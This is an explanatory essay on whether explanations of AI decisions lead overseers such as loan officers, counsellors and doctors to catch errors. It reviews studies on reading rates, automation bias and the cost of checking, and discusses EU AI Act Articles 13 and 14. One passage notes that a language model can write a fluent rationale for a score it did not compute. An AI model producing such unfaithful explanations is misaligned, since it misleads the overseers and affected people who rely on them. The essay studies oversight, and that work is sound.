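# Do Explanations of AI Decisions Lead to Human Oversight?

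## What transparency rules assume people will do with an explanation

Before approving or refusing a loan, a loan officer who works with an AI system typically sees a score that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay and some reasons for the score, such as a short credit history or a large existing debt. Those reasons are an explanation, a term that covers any statement, in any format, of why an AI system produced a particular output. Many rules for AI require explanations. Lawmakers expect someone to read the explanations, judge whether the system got the case right, and correct the decision if it did not.

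Researchers in explainable AI, the field that builds these explanations, have largely shared this expectation. Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) point out in their position paper, *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, that the field assumes users want explanations and will engage with them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) admit that they designed an experiment assuming participants would read every explanation in detail, and dropped that assumption only when they saw their data.

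### Formats and readers

A feature-importance explanation shows how much each input pushed the output one way or the other. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) tested this format at a public employment service in the European Union, where counsellors judge how likely each newly registered jobseeker is to stay out of work for a year or more. The study's model gave counsellors a low, medium or high risk rating and the raw score behind it. Of the 156 counsellors, 79 also saw six of the jobseeker's features. For a high rating, these were the six that raised the score most. For a medium rating, they were three that raised it and three that lowered it. Counsellors could keep the rating or replace it with their own.

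The six features came from SHAP, a method based on cooperative game theory that divides the output among the inputs. In an invented example, the average candidate has a 30% risk and this one has 55%. SHAP might split the 25-point difference into +17 for a long spell out of work, +12 for age and −4 for a degree. Each share is the average change in the output from adding that input, across every possible order of adding the inputs.

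The same content can be presented in several ways. Spillner's participants predicted which university students would drop out. Depending on their group, they saw feature importance as red and green highlighting on the student's data, as a bar chart or as a longer text. A narrative explanation also gives a rationale in ordinary prose, which a language model now usually writes. Other formats don't show how the inputs were weighed. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) presents a toolkit of explanation methods, one of which shows a loan officer earlier customers with similar profiles and repayment records. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the decision, for example that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had €2,000 less debt. In the experiment behind *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024), participants imagined themselves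 as loan applicants and rated how much counterfactuals and other machine-generated explanations would help them change the model's decision.

The loan officer and the employment counsellor are overseers, who review AI recommendations and can accept or reject them. The applicant is the affected person, the one the decision is about, and needs something different from the same explanation. *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021) gives the example of an applicant who learns that the main reason for refusal was a high number of credit inquiries on the account. That is useful, but the applicant still doesn't know how to reduce the number or which types of inquiry count.

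Outside watchdogs, such as regulators, auditors, journalists, researchers and campaign groups, usually care about a pattern across many decisions. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) models a regulator who wants to know whether a lender's credit score has a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages one group of applicants. The regulator can require a model simple enough to explain in full, or allow a complex one and require an explanation focused on the aspects of the score most informative about disparate impact. The complex model with the targeted explanation did better, even on disparate impact. This is about the strongest case for explanations in the modelling literature, though it assumes the regulator will study the explanation and respond to it.

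### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case for requiring explanations runs like this:

1. The organisation that uses the AI system provides an explanation.
2. The reader opens it and reads it.
3. The reader evaluates it correctly, and so can tell a sound output from a faulty one.
4. The reader acts on that judgement.
5. The action changes the outcome.

All five assumptions have to hold in the same case for people to correct a mistake. The mistake goes uncorrected if nobody opens the explanation, however good it is, or if a manager ignores an objection.

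Acting on an explanation means different things for different readers. The overseer overrides the recommendation by deciding against it. The affected person asks for reconsideration, using whatever rights the law provides. The watchdog investigates, publishes or goes to court, which is more likely to change future decisions than the one explained.

Real systems have failed at both ends of the list. The EDPS supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) describes how the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements, so an expert watchdog never got to read the material freely. In Poland, advisers at public employment offices had formal authority to override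 a profiling algorithm, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

The EDPS lists "Transparency and explainable AI improve human oversight" as a flawed assumption, but its objection is narrower than that suggests. It accepts that explanations can help people understand how a system generally works, and elsewhere in the document it recommends that decisions be explainable. It worries that explanations tend to clarify routine decisions, while a reviewer is most needed when the system meets something it cannot handle. The EDPS is therefore questioning premise 3, and does not address whether anyone reads the explanations.

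*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general account. It defines oversight as deliberate work that combines monitoring with intervening, and measures its effectiveness by how much it reduces the frequency or severity of harm. In this account, catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the overseer is capable of identifying them, and whether the available interventions work. The first two conditions belong to premise 3 and the last to premise 5. The paper says that explainability may be a prerequisite for effective oversight, which is a much weaker claim than that explainability produces oversight.

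### Where Articles 13 and 14 rely on the premises

The EU's AI Act is the most prominent law based on this reasoning. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives as one reason for the law that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to assess whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged. The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. It divides those duties between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it, such as the bank in the loan example.

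The European Commission's *Article 13* text covers premise 1, with some gaps. A high-risk system must be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply instructions for use that describe, "where applicable", the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output. So Article 13 does not guarantee a separate explanation for every decision. The information is meant for the deploying organisation, so the bank still has to pass it on to the officer.

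The European Commission's *Article 14* text concerns the officer. It requires the provider to supply the system so that the people who oversee it "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations and to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. Both abilities serve premise 3. Overseers must likewise be enabled to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, which is premise 4, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The stated aim of these measures, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, depends on premise 5.

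Premise 2 is missing from both Articles. Neither obliges an overseer to open or read an explanation. The operative word is "enabled", so a bank could give its officers all of these abilities without any officer using them. Article 14 does require the checking itself in one case. When a system identifies a person remotely by face or other biometric features, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For a credit score, the law requires only that checking be possible.

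The drafters anticipated part of the problem by requiring that overseers be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Article 14 calls this tendency automation bias, the only cognitive bias that the Act mentions. An officer who accepts a score mainly because a computer produced it has in effect automated the decision, however the legal tests of human involvement would classify it. But someone can be aware of the tendency and still give in to it, for example late in the day with many files left. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds the awareness requirement hard to enforce and argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that Article 14 treats oversight as a matter between one system and its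 designated human, although the quality of that person's judgement depends heavily on colleagues, developers and the people whom the decisions affect. The five premises share this simplification because they also follow a single reader.

As of December 2026, neither Article applies yet. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. Systems already on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. The duties were postponed partly because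 the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have so far published one standard, on quality management. Providers therefore have little official detail on what counts as an adequate interpretation tool.

### What happens when the premises hold only sometimes

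None of the premises has to fail completely for oversight to become thin. The following figures are illustrative and come from no study. Suppose the bank always provides an explanation, half of overseers read it, 40% of those who read spot a given error, and 70% of those who spot it act. Suppose also that acting always puts the decision right. Then

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.14

and overseers correct 14% of errors by way of the explanation. The other 86% go through, although no single figure in the chain looks disastrous. An officer might of course catch some of those from the application form alone, without opening anything.

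The multiplication is valid if each figure covers cases in which the AI is wrong and each step is measured among the people who completed the previous one. But organisations are more likely to know how often staff open explanations overall. If the AI gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong and overseers open the explanation for 500 of the 1,000, the number of errors they correct depends on how many of the 100 wrong decisions are among those 500.

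| Where the reading falls | Wrong cases read (of 100) | Right cases read (of 900) | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 50 | 450 | 14 |
| Mainly where the errors are | 90 | 410 | 25 |
| Mainly elsewhere | 10 | 490 | 3 |

An audit that reported only "staff open half of all explanations" would describe all three rows equally well.

People may read explanations selectively. Spillner's participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and when the two agreed they spent roughly 46% less time on the final decision. If time is a reasonable proxy for reading, they paid more attention to disagreements. That helps when the AI is wrong and the person was right to begin with, but not when both make the same error, because people move on when they see that the AI agrees. Interviews with users of AI agents in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggest that people also adjust their checking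 to the perceived stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Whether this works better than reading at random depends on whether cues such as low confidence coincide with the AI's mistakes.

The 14% also leaves out correct recommendations that overseers wrongly reject. If overseers spread their reading evenly, they open 450 explanations of correct recommendations. If they wrongly reject 5% of those 450 recommendations, they create about 22 new errors while fixing 14. Rejecting around 3% is enough to cancel the benefit, because correct recommendations are so much more common than wrong ones in this example.

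### When the explanation itself is wrong

The premises concern what people do with an explanation. Whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it gives the reasons that produced the output, is a technical question, and an unfaithful explanation can mislead even a careful reader. For example, a credit model might rely heavily on the applicant's postcode while its explanation lists only income and debt. The officer could read every line, find those grounds sensible and confirm the refusal. More time or better training in reading explanations would not reveal the role of the postcode.

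Common explanation methods lose some information about the model. Wan and colleagues describe explanations as compressed versions of it. For example, SHAP picks out a handful of important features, while LIME, another popular method, fits a simple linear model around the case at hand. A counsellor who sees only six features may miss a flaw in what the method left out. Narrative explanations carry a further risk, because a language model can write a fluent rationale for a score it did not compute.

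Spillner and colleagues produced a striking example, for practical reasons. In the first round of their study they had trouble building a model that was suitably mediocre, so they fixed the AI's answers in advance, 11 right and 4 wrong. They then worked backwards, calculating how well each item of a student's data fitted the answer they had already chosen, and coloured the table accordingly. Participants saw what looked like an ordinary feature-importance explanation of a decision that no model had made. (The second round used a real model and SHAP.)

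*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports an experiment in which 200 people acted as if they were deciding whether to approve a dog-breed classifier for use. They saw one of several types of explanation, or none, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier. The classifier might have relied on a spurious signal, a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the training pictures but has nothing to do with the dog. The researchers told one group, but not the other, that such signals might be present. They concluded that explanations may be ineffective for detecting flaws the user does not already know about. Loan officers are in a similar position, because nobody gives them a list of the credit model's hidden flaws.

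## How closely people read explanations, and when

Some of the most direct evidence on whether people read explanations comes from the drop-out experiment by Spillner and colleagues. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked each one to judge 15 Portuguese students, with the stated purpose of directing extra support to those who would otherwise leave. A table showed each student's grades, credits, family background, tuition payments and debts. The researchers never told participants whether their choices were right.

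Of the 283 people in the analysis, 72 saw the AI's answer with no explanation, 74 saw it with the highlighting, 63 with the bar chart and 74 with the text. In 44.8% of cases, participants made their final choice less than five seconds after the AI's answer appeared, and the median time was 5.9 seconds. Some of the quick responses presumably came from the 72 people who had no explanation to read.

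How long people took depended heavily on the format of the explanation. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those with highlighting took 1.9 times as long, those with the bar chart 3.2 times and those with the text 4.0 times. Even so, most people probably didn't read the texts to the end. The baseline in the researchers' statistical model is about 4 seconds, which puts the time for people shown the text at roughly 16 seconds. The sample text in the paper is about 275 words long and would take most adults more than a minute to read. It opens with exam results and paid-up fees, and doesn't mention until the third paragraph that being male slightly lowered the student's predicted chance of graduating. Someone who stopped after the first few lines would have missed this, although it is the kind of reason oversight is supposed to catch.

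In the second round of the study, which tested the text and the bar chart, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations telling participants to choose the wrong answer, against both the data and the AI. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check in the questionnaire, 87% didn't follow the instruction. The rest of the data didn't fit the researchers' first explanation, that almost nobody had taken the task seriously. First answers, given before the AI's answer appeared, were right 65.4% of the time when they took under two seconds, compared with about 50% for random guessing, and slower first answers were no more accurate.

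Final choices that took longer were not more accurate either. Choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, while those that took over 20 seconds were right 66.8% of the time. This is weak evidence about the value of reading, because people spend longer on cases they find difficult, and anyone who copied the AI every time would have scored 73% without reading anything.

The hidden instruction behind the 87% figure was in the easiest of the 15 cases. Every participant had already answered that case correctly, and the AI gave the same answer. The researchers concede that they hid the instruction too well. Following it also meant giving an answer that participants knew was wrong, so some who found it may have refused. The figure therefore describes how many people miss a detail when they have the least reason to look for one, and the rate could be much lower when a recommendation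 surprises them.

The researchers chose these analyses after seeing the data, so the patterns need to be confirmed in a study designed to test them. It is also unclear how well the patterns apply to real work. The participants' choices did not affect any students. A loan officer has more at stake, but may also have hundreds of files to review instead of 15.

### The errors that agreement hides

Spillner's participants hurried through the cases where the AI agreed with them, so errors that the person and the AI share are the least likely to be noticed. The study's accuracy figures give a rough idea of how common such errors are.

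Participants' first answers were right 65.5% of the time and the AI's about 73%. Suppose the errors are independent, so that the AI is no more likely to be wrong about a student whom the person has misjudged. Then 100 cases divide like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person's first answer right | 48 | 18 |
| Person's first answer wrong | 25 | 9 |

Because there are only two possible answers, a person and an AI who are both wrong give the same answer. The chance that both are wrong is 0.345 × 0.27, or about 9 in 100. So in about a third of the AI's 27 errors per 100 cases, the person has made the same mistake and sees no reason to question the AI.

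Concentrating on disagreements is still a sensible way to spend limited time. On these numbers, the AI is wrong in 18 of the 43 disagreements (42%) and in 9 of the 57 agreements (16%). But the policy does nothing to catch those nine errors, and nine is probably an underestimate. The person and the model work from the same table, so both will misjudge a student with good grades and no debts who leaves because a parent falls ill. A credit model trained on loan officers' past decisions may also reproduce the officers' habits. If the person shared 18 of the AI's 27 errors instead of 9, only the other 9 would show up as disagreements.

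Agreement also seems to settle the matter. Participants went back on an answer that the AI had just endorsed in only 0.68% of cases.

All this assumes that the person already has a view, as the experiment's design ensured. The researchers believe that people who form a quick impression without recording it will behave in much the same way, but this analysis excludes the 150 participants who saw the AI's answer immediately. An officer who sees the credit score before thinking about the applicant has no opinion that the score could contradict.

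### Whether disagreement sends people to the explanation

Spillner and colleagues timed the whole final choice, so participants may have spent the extra seconds looking at the student's table again rather than reading the explanation. Participants who saw no explanation also slowed down when the AI disagreed, and by a similar proportion. But the slowdown in seconds was larger when there was an explanation to read (the model's estimates are about 7 seconds with an explanation and 2 without), which suggests that participants spent some of that time reading.

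Eye-tracking can separate the two. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tested intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed doses from a supposed AI alongside four explanations, and the doctors could revise their prescriptions. One explanation ranked the five most important inputs, one predicted how the change in dose would affect the patient's risk of death, one compared the recommended dose with the alternatives, and one listed the past cases that had most influenced the recommendation. The researchers had in fact made up every recommendation, and some were unsafe because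 they gave far too much or too little of a drug.

The 19 doctors with usable recordings made an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Most of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. The best estimate is therefore that doctors fixated on the explanations about a quarter more often when the advice was unsafe, but this estimate is very uncertain, and the study was too small to rule out chance.

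Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) report in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* how all 38 doctors in the experiment responded, including those whose eye-tracking failed. The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They would have stopped or asked for a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe recommendations. But they did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more after unsafe advice either.

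The doctors probably didn't need the explanations. Each had just assessed the patient and settled on a dose, and the unsafe doses were extreme, so the doctors could spot the error from the number alone. That is encouraging for oversight, but the explanations seem to have contributed little. The researchers did not test subtler errors, where a doctor might have needed the reasons.

### When an explanation draws attention from the evidence

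Reading an explanation can take attention away from the case. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tracked the eyes of 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or assistant managers who plan shifts. Each person reviewed six AI suggestions for improving a shift plan, such as giving a particular nurse the day off, and another six that came with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing". When suggestions came with reasons, the median share of viewing time spent on the advice panel rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share spent on the schedule fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Staff accepted about four and a half of the six suggestions with or without reasons.

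Rollwagen and colleagues infer that the explanations partly replaced checking, because staff took the mere presence of a reason as reassurance. They may be right, but the evidence is thin. The reasons appeared inside the advice panel, so staff had more to read there, and a larger share of viewing time on the panel leaves a smaller share for everything else. Average time on the schedule did fall, from 124 seconds to 104, but the drop could be due to chance. The study also didn't measure whether the suggestions were good, so it can't show that less time on the schedule led to worse decisions. It shows more clearly that three of the 16 staff missed the explanations altogether, while wearing eye-tracking glasses and thinking aloud for a researcher.

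Other explanations can lead people to look more closely at the evidence. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, had 56 medical students and doctors judge whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI was wrong on six of the 24 images. Half the participants could open a card that named the region to check and the signs to look for, but gave no verdict of its own. When the AI was wrong, people who had the card available looked back and forth between the AI's answer and the X-ray more often, and spent longer on the X-ray, than people who did not. The wrong advice always appeared with the same six images, so features of those images may have contributed to the difference.

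The two studies differ in what the reader has to do with the explanation. A planner can accept "reduction of overstaffing" as it stands, but a prompt to check the lower part of the lung is useful only to someone who then looks at the lung. If that difference is what matters, an explanation that directs the reader back to the evidence may improve oversight more than one that sounds complete.

A very small pilot in radiology gives this a little more support. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists read chest X-rays with and without boxes around suspected nodules. When a box correctly marked a nodule, they found it 1.3 seconds sooner, but they also read for 4.9 seconds longer and searched more of the lungs. The boxes showed where to look without giving a reason. The session with boxes always came first,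 so some of the extra time may be due to an unfamiliar set-up. The effect may not be general, since Matsumoto and colleagues cite a mammography study in which readers with AI support searched less of the breast.

### Explanations that people have to open

Many systems put the explanation behind a button, so the first question is whether people press it. Some of the highest rates come from tutoring software. In *Toward Personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019) studied a program that teaches university students an algorithm and offers a hint when it detects habits associated with poor learning. Students could press a button labelled "Why am I delivered this hint?" to see up to six pages about how the program had reached its conclusion. On average, they opened the explanation for 75% of the hints they received.

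That average leaves out six of the 30 students, who never pressed the button. Counting them as zero lowers it to 60%. They said afterwards that the hint was already clear enough or that they hadn't wanted one. The other 24 looked at the explanations for an average of 38.5 seconds per hint, as measured by eye-tracking, but individual averages ranged from under one second to 140 seconds. Nobody opened the page on how the program had calculated a hint's rank.

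Unsurprisingly, these students were keener than Spillner's participants, since they had come to learn and the hints were about their own behaviour. They received only 2.6 hints each on average, so we can learn little from them about what someone does with the two-hundredth explanation.

Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, then tested students who scored low on conscientiousness and on need for cognition, the inclination to take on mentally demanding tasks. Of the 16 who had to press a button to open the explanations, only seven ever did. For another 20, the first page opened automatically with each hint, and a message asked them to reconsider if they closed the explanation early. This group looked at the explanations for an average of 34.1 seconds per hint, compared with 6.6 seconds in the group with the button. The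 effect seemed to wear off. Students mostly looked at the first page for between 5 and 40 seconds each of the first three times it appeared, and for 5 seconds or less from the fourth time on.

Usage figures from systems in everyday use are much scarcer. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) followed 156 nurses at a hospital in Taiwan that began using AI to plan shifts in July 2023. Each nurse could view a SHAP breakdown of the reasons for their own shifts, and all of them had an hour's training that covered how to interpret it. Over the next six months, 82 nurses (52.6%) viewed the explanations regularly, defined as at least once per scheduling cycle. These nurses were reading about their own working hours. An overseer reading about a stranger has less personal reason to look, so the figure is probably not a minimum for overseers.

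In a survey at the same hospital, 122 of the 156 nurses said the explanations helped them understand their shifts, 40 more than the number who viewed them regularly. Some of the 40 may have looked now and then, and others may have heard the reasons from someone else. One manager described looking up the explanation whenever a nurse questioned an assignment. Spillner's timings also showed people reading explanations when they disagreed, but here the manager looked up the explanation instead of the nurse.

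### What clicks, time and gaze can show

These measures are all indirect evidence of reading. A click shows only that the explanation appeared on the screen. Time limits how much someone could have read, since nobody can read 275 words in five seconds, but a full minute might include an interruption such as a phone call. Gaze is better evidence because it separates looking at the explanation from looking at everything around it. It still can't show whether the person understood anything, and a long look can mean interest or confusion.

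In the intensive-care study, doctors rated the explanation based on past cases 1.4 out of 4 for usefulness, compared with 3.2 for the explanations in general. Yet relative to its size on the screen, they looked at it more than at any of the other three. They may not have been able to make sense of it, which would explain both the low rating and the extra looking. Across all four explanations, Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between how useful doctors said an explanation was and how much they looked at it, so a satisfaction survey is a poor guide to attention.

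Logs of hovers and clicks have a similar problem. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard that showed how fairly a job-matching algorithm treated different groups. The dashboard was closer to what a watchdog would read than to an explanation of a single decision. Participants could hover over a score to see a sentence about what it meant. They then took a test of how well they understood the scores, and the median result was 43%. Hovers, clicks and page visits did not predict the results. Participants' comments suggest this was because people hovered both when they were curious and when they were lost.

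Participants' opinions of the dashboard were no more reliable. Seven named its diagram of possible causes as the most helpful part, but only two of them had used it for its intended task. Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the most disadvantaged group, and those who spent longer on the task were more likely to do so. Understanding the scores made no detectable difference, presumably because anyone could pick out the lowest score without knowing what it measured.

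This does not necessarily contradict Spillner's result, where slower choices were if anything less accurate, because Spillner's timings mix easy cases with hard ones. Verheyden's participants all faced the same kind of task, so their extra time is more likely to reflect effort. If a bank logged how long each officer kept explanations open, its data would also mix easy and hard cases. Unless it measured how hard the files were, it could easily mistake an officer with difficult cases for a careful one.

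The surest way to find out whether people have read something is to ask them about its contents. But as Spillner and colleagues point out, people who expect questions may read more closely than they otherwise would. Their hidden instruction avoided this problem because nobody knew it was there, and the idea deserves another try with a better design. The instruction could ask participants to report a harmless detail, so that nobody has to give a wrong answer to pass, and it could appear in hard cases as well as easy ones. Most importantly, it should appear both when the AI agrees with the person and when it disagrees. Comparing how often people pass in each case would show directly how much reading depends on disagreement.

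## When checking an explanation takes more effort than it seems worth

In several of the experiments so far, people paid more attention when the AI surprised them. They may have been saving their effort for the cases that needed it, or following a habit that happened to look sensible. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose between doing the task alone, checking the AI's answer, and accepting it unchecked. People weigh the effort of each option against what they stand to gain, often without noticing, and skip the check when it doesn't seem worth the effort.

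This would explain why earlier experiments had mostly failed to show that explanations reduce overreliance, the acceptance of wrong AI advice. In one of them, participants answered questions about a text, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the text, so the explanation gave them no new reason to check the AI's answer.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes because they could adjust the difficulty. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was real. They ran five studies with 731 people recruited through Prolific, using mazes that were 10, 25 or 50 squares a side. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone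 who followed it could find the mistake.

The table gives the main differences in overreliance. A positive number means more overreliance in the first condition than in the second.

| Study | Conditions compared | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medium mazes vs easy mazes, no explanation | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| 1 | No explanation vs highlighted route, easy mazes | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
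| 1 | No explanation vs highlighted route, medium mazes | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| 1 | No explanation vs highlighted route, hard mazes | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| 2 | Written directions vs highlighted route, medium mazes | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| 2 | Written directions vs highlighted route, hard mazes | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| 4 | 1 cent vs 50 cents per correct answer, hard mazes | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |
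| 4 | No explanation vs highlighted route, hard mazes with pay | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |

These are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points. They look like log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes. If so, 1.74 means the odds of accepting a wrong answer were nearly six times as high without the highlighted route. At that ratio, someone who accepted half of the AI's wrong answers without the route would accept about 15% of them with it.

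In Study 1, the highlighted route clearly reduced overreliance only in the hardest mazes. That fits the account, because anyone can solve a small maze at a glance, so the route saves no effort. In a large maze, checking whether the route crosses a wall is much quicker than searching for a way through. A smaller benefit in medium mazes is also quite possible, since the estimate is in the same direction as in the hard mazes and the interval only just includes zero.

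Study 2 kept the mazes the same and made the explanation harder to use. New participants got the route in words ("left, up, right") and had to trace it themselves. They overrelied more than people with the highlighted line, and about as much as people with no explanation.

In contrast, one version of Study 3 turned the line blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. This result is less practical than it sounds, because a system that can detect where its route crosses a wall can also detect that its answer is wrong, and could have corrected it.

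Higher pay also reduced overreliance in Study 4, where participants earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The highlighted route had a larger effect than the higher pay.

Study 5 measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants could earn 100 credits working with only the AI's answer, or earn less and get an explanation too. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice until the two offers seemed equally good. People gave up 18.6 more credits for a highlighted route than for written directions (interval 9.5 to 27.8), and 17.0 more for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in an easy one (5.2 to 28.7). In the medium mazes, 100 credits were worth ten cents, so the preference for highlighting was worth less than two cents a maze.

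The maze task suits explanations because the route contains everything needed to prove the answer right or wrong. Most explanations of real decisions lack that information. A loan officer who learns that a short credit history raised the applicant's risk score still doesn't know whether this applicant would repay. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge this limit for SHAP, the method behind the employment counsellors' explanations. Helena Vasconcelos also told Stanford HAI, in *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), that developers have few techniques that make checking substantially less work than doing the task by hand.

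### A rule for when checking pays

The account can be boiled down to a rule, which is a simplification for illustration and does not come from the paper. Check when

q × d × b > c

where q is the chance that the AI is wrong, d is the chance that checking reveals the error, b is the benefit of correcting it and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose a loan officer uses an AI that is wrong in 20% of cases, and checking its explanation reveals half of the errors. Correcting an error is worth €2 to the officer because it avoids an awkward complaint. Each check takes 30 seconds, which costs €0.30 at €36 an hour. The expected benefit to the officer is only 0.2 × 0.5 × €2 = €0.20, so it makes sense for the officer to skip the check. But if a wrong refusal costs the applicant €200, the same check is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × €200 = €20 to the applicant, more than sixty times its cost.

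With these numbers, the officer gains from checking only if the AI is wrong more than 30% of the time. Once the applicant's loss is included, checking benefits society if the error rate is above 0.3%. Nearly every system a bank would seriously consider using has an error rate between these two thresholds.

A more accurate AI therefore gives the officer less reason to check. At an error rate of 1%, a check is worth one cent to the officer but still €1 to the applicant. Better accuracy can even leave applicants worse off. If the AI is wrong 40% of the time, the officer checks and catches half the errors, so 20 of every 100 decisions are still wrong. If a better model is wrong 25% of the time, the officer stops checking, and 25 of every 100 are wrong. Once the error rate falls below 20%, applicants are better off than with the first model, even if nobody checks.

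The rule also fits Spillner's drop-out experiment, where people hurried when the AI agreed with them. With the error rates estimated earlier and the same values for d, b and c, a check is worth €0.42 after a disagreement and €0.16 after an agreement. Since a check costs €0.30, it is worthwhile only after a disagreement.

Explanations affect both d and c in the rule. Reading the text explanation in that experiment takes a minute or more, which costs over €0.60 at the officer's wage. It would be worth reading only if it revealed much more than a 30-second check does. If an explanation leaves out the real reason for a refusal, such as the applicant's postcode, d for that error is close to zero and no amount of pay makes reading it worthwhile.

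The rule leaves out three factors. The officer acts on a guess about q, not its true value. Checking can also lead someone to reject a correct recommendation, which would lower the benefit of checking. And people sometimes avoid an explanation because they would rather not know what it says, even when reading it takes no effort.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a similar result for the choice between accepting the AI's answer and working it out alone. Let a be the AI's chance of being right, h the person's, e the cost of the effort and s the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong answer. Working alone gains (h − a) × s in expectation and costs e, so a rational person accepts the AI's answer whenever

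a ≥ h − e/s

Suppose a person is right 80% of the time, an AI is right 75% of the time, the effort is worth 5 cents and 50 cents is at stake. The threshold for accepting the AI's advice is 0.80 − 0.05/0.50 = 0.70, so the person accepts advice that is less accurate than their own judgement. The person already knows both accuracy rates and reasons correctly, so better information about the AI's accuracy would not change the decision, but less effort or higher stakes could.

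### Time pressure and caseload

An officer's wage is a poor measure of the burden that a 30-second check adds to a full caseload. An officer who handles 60 files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. With 300 files, that falls to 96 seconds, and a 30-second check takes almost a third of it. The officer has to make up the time elsewhere, for example by looking less closely at another file or working into the evening. The benefit of catching an error is the same with either caseload.

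*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect with logic puzzles in which 316 participants chose medicines for sick aliens. Some saw the AI's recommendation and explanation before deciding, some only after giving their own answer, some got a mixture and some had no help. Half of the design had a countdown for each puzzle. With the countdown, people who saw the recommendation first were faster than the other groups and accepted more wrong advice. This difference did not appear without the countdown. At work, the AI's score is usually at the top of the file, so people see it first, as did the group that accepted more wrong advice under time pressure.

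Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time for feature-importance explanations of individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. Their request was reasonable, because they would only have to read a validation study once for all their patients, but would have to read a new explanation for each one. However, a validation study can't show that the tool is wrong about a particular patient.

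Holstein and colleagues expect the problem to be worst in medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where caseloads are large and pay may not reflect the value of independent judgement. They also point out that bonuses are hard to introduce for staff on fixed salaries, who make up most of the overseers the law is meant to cover.

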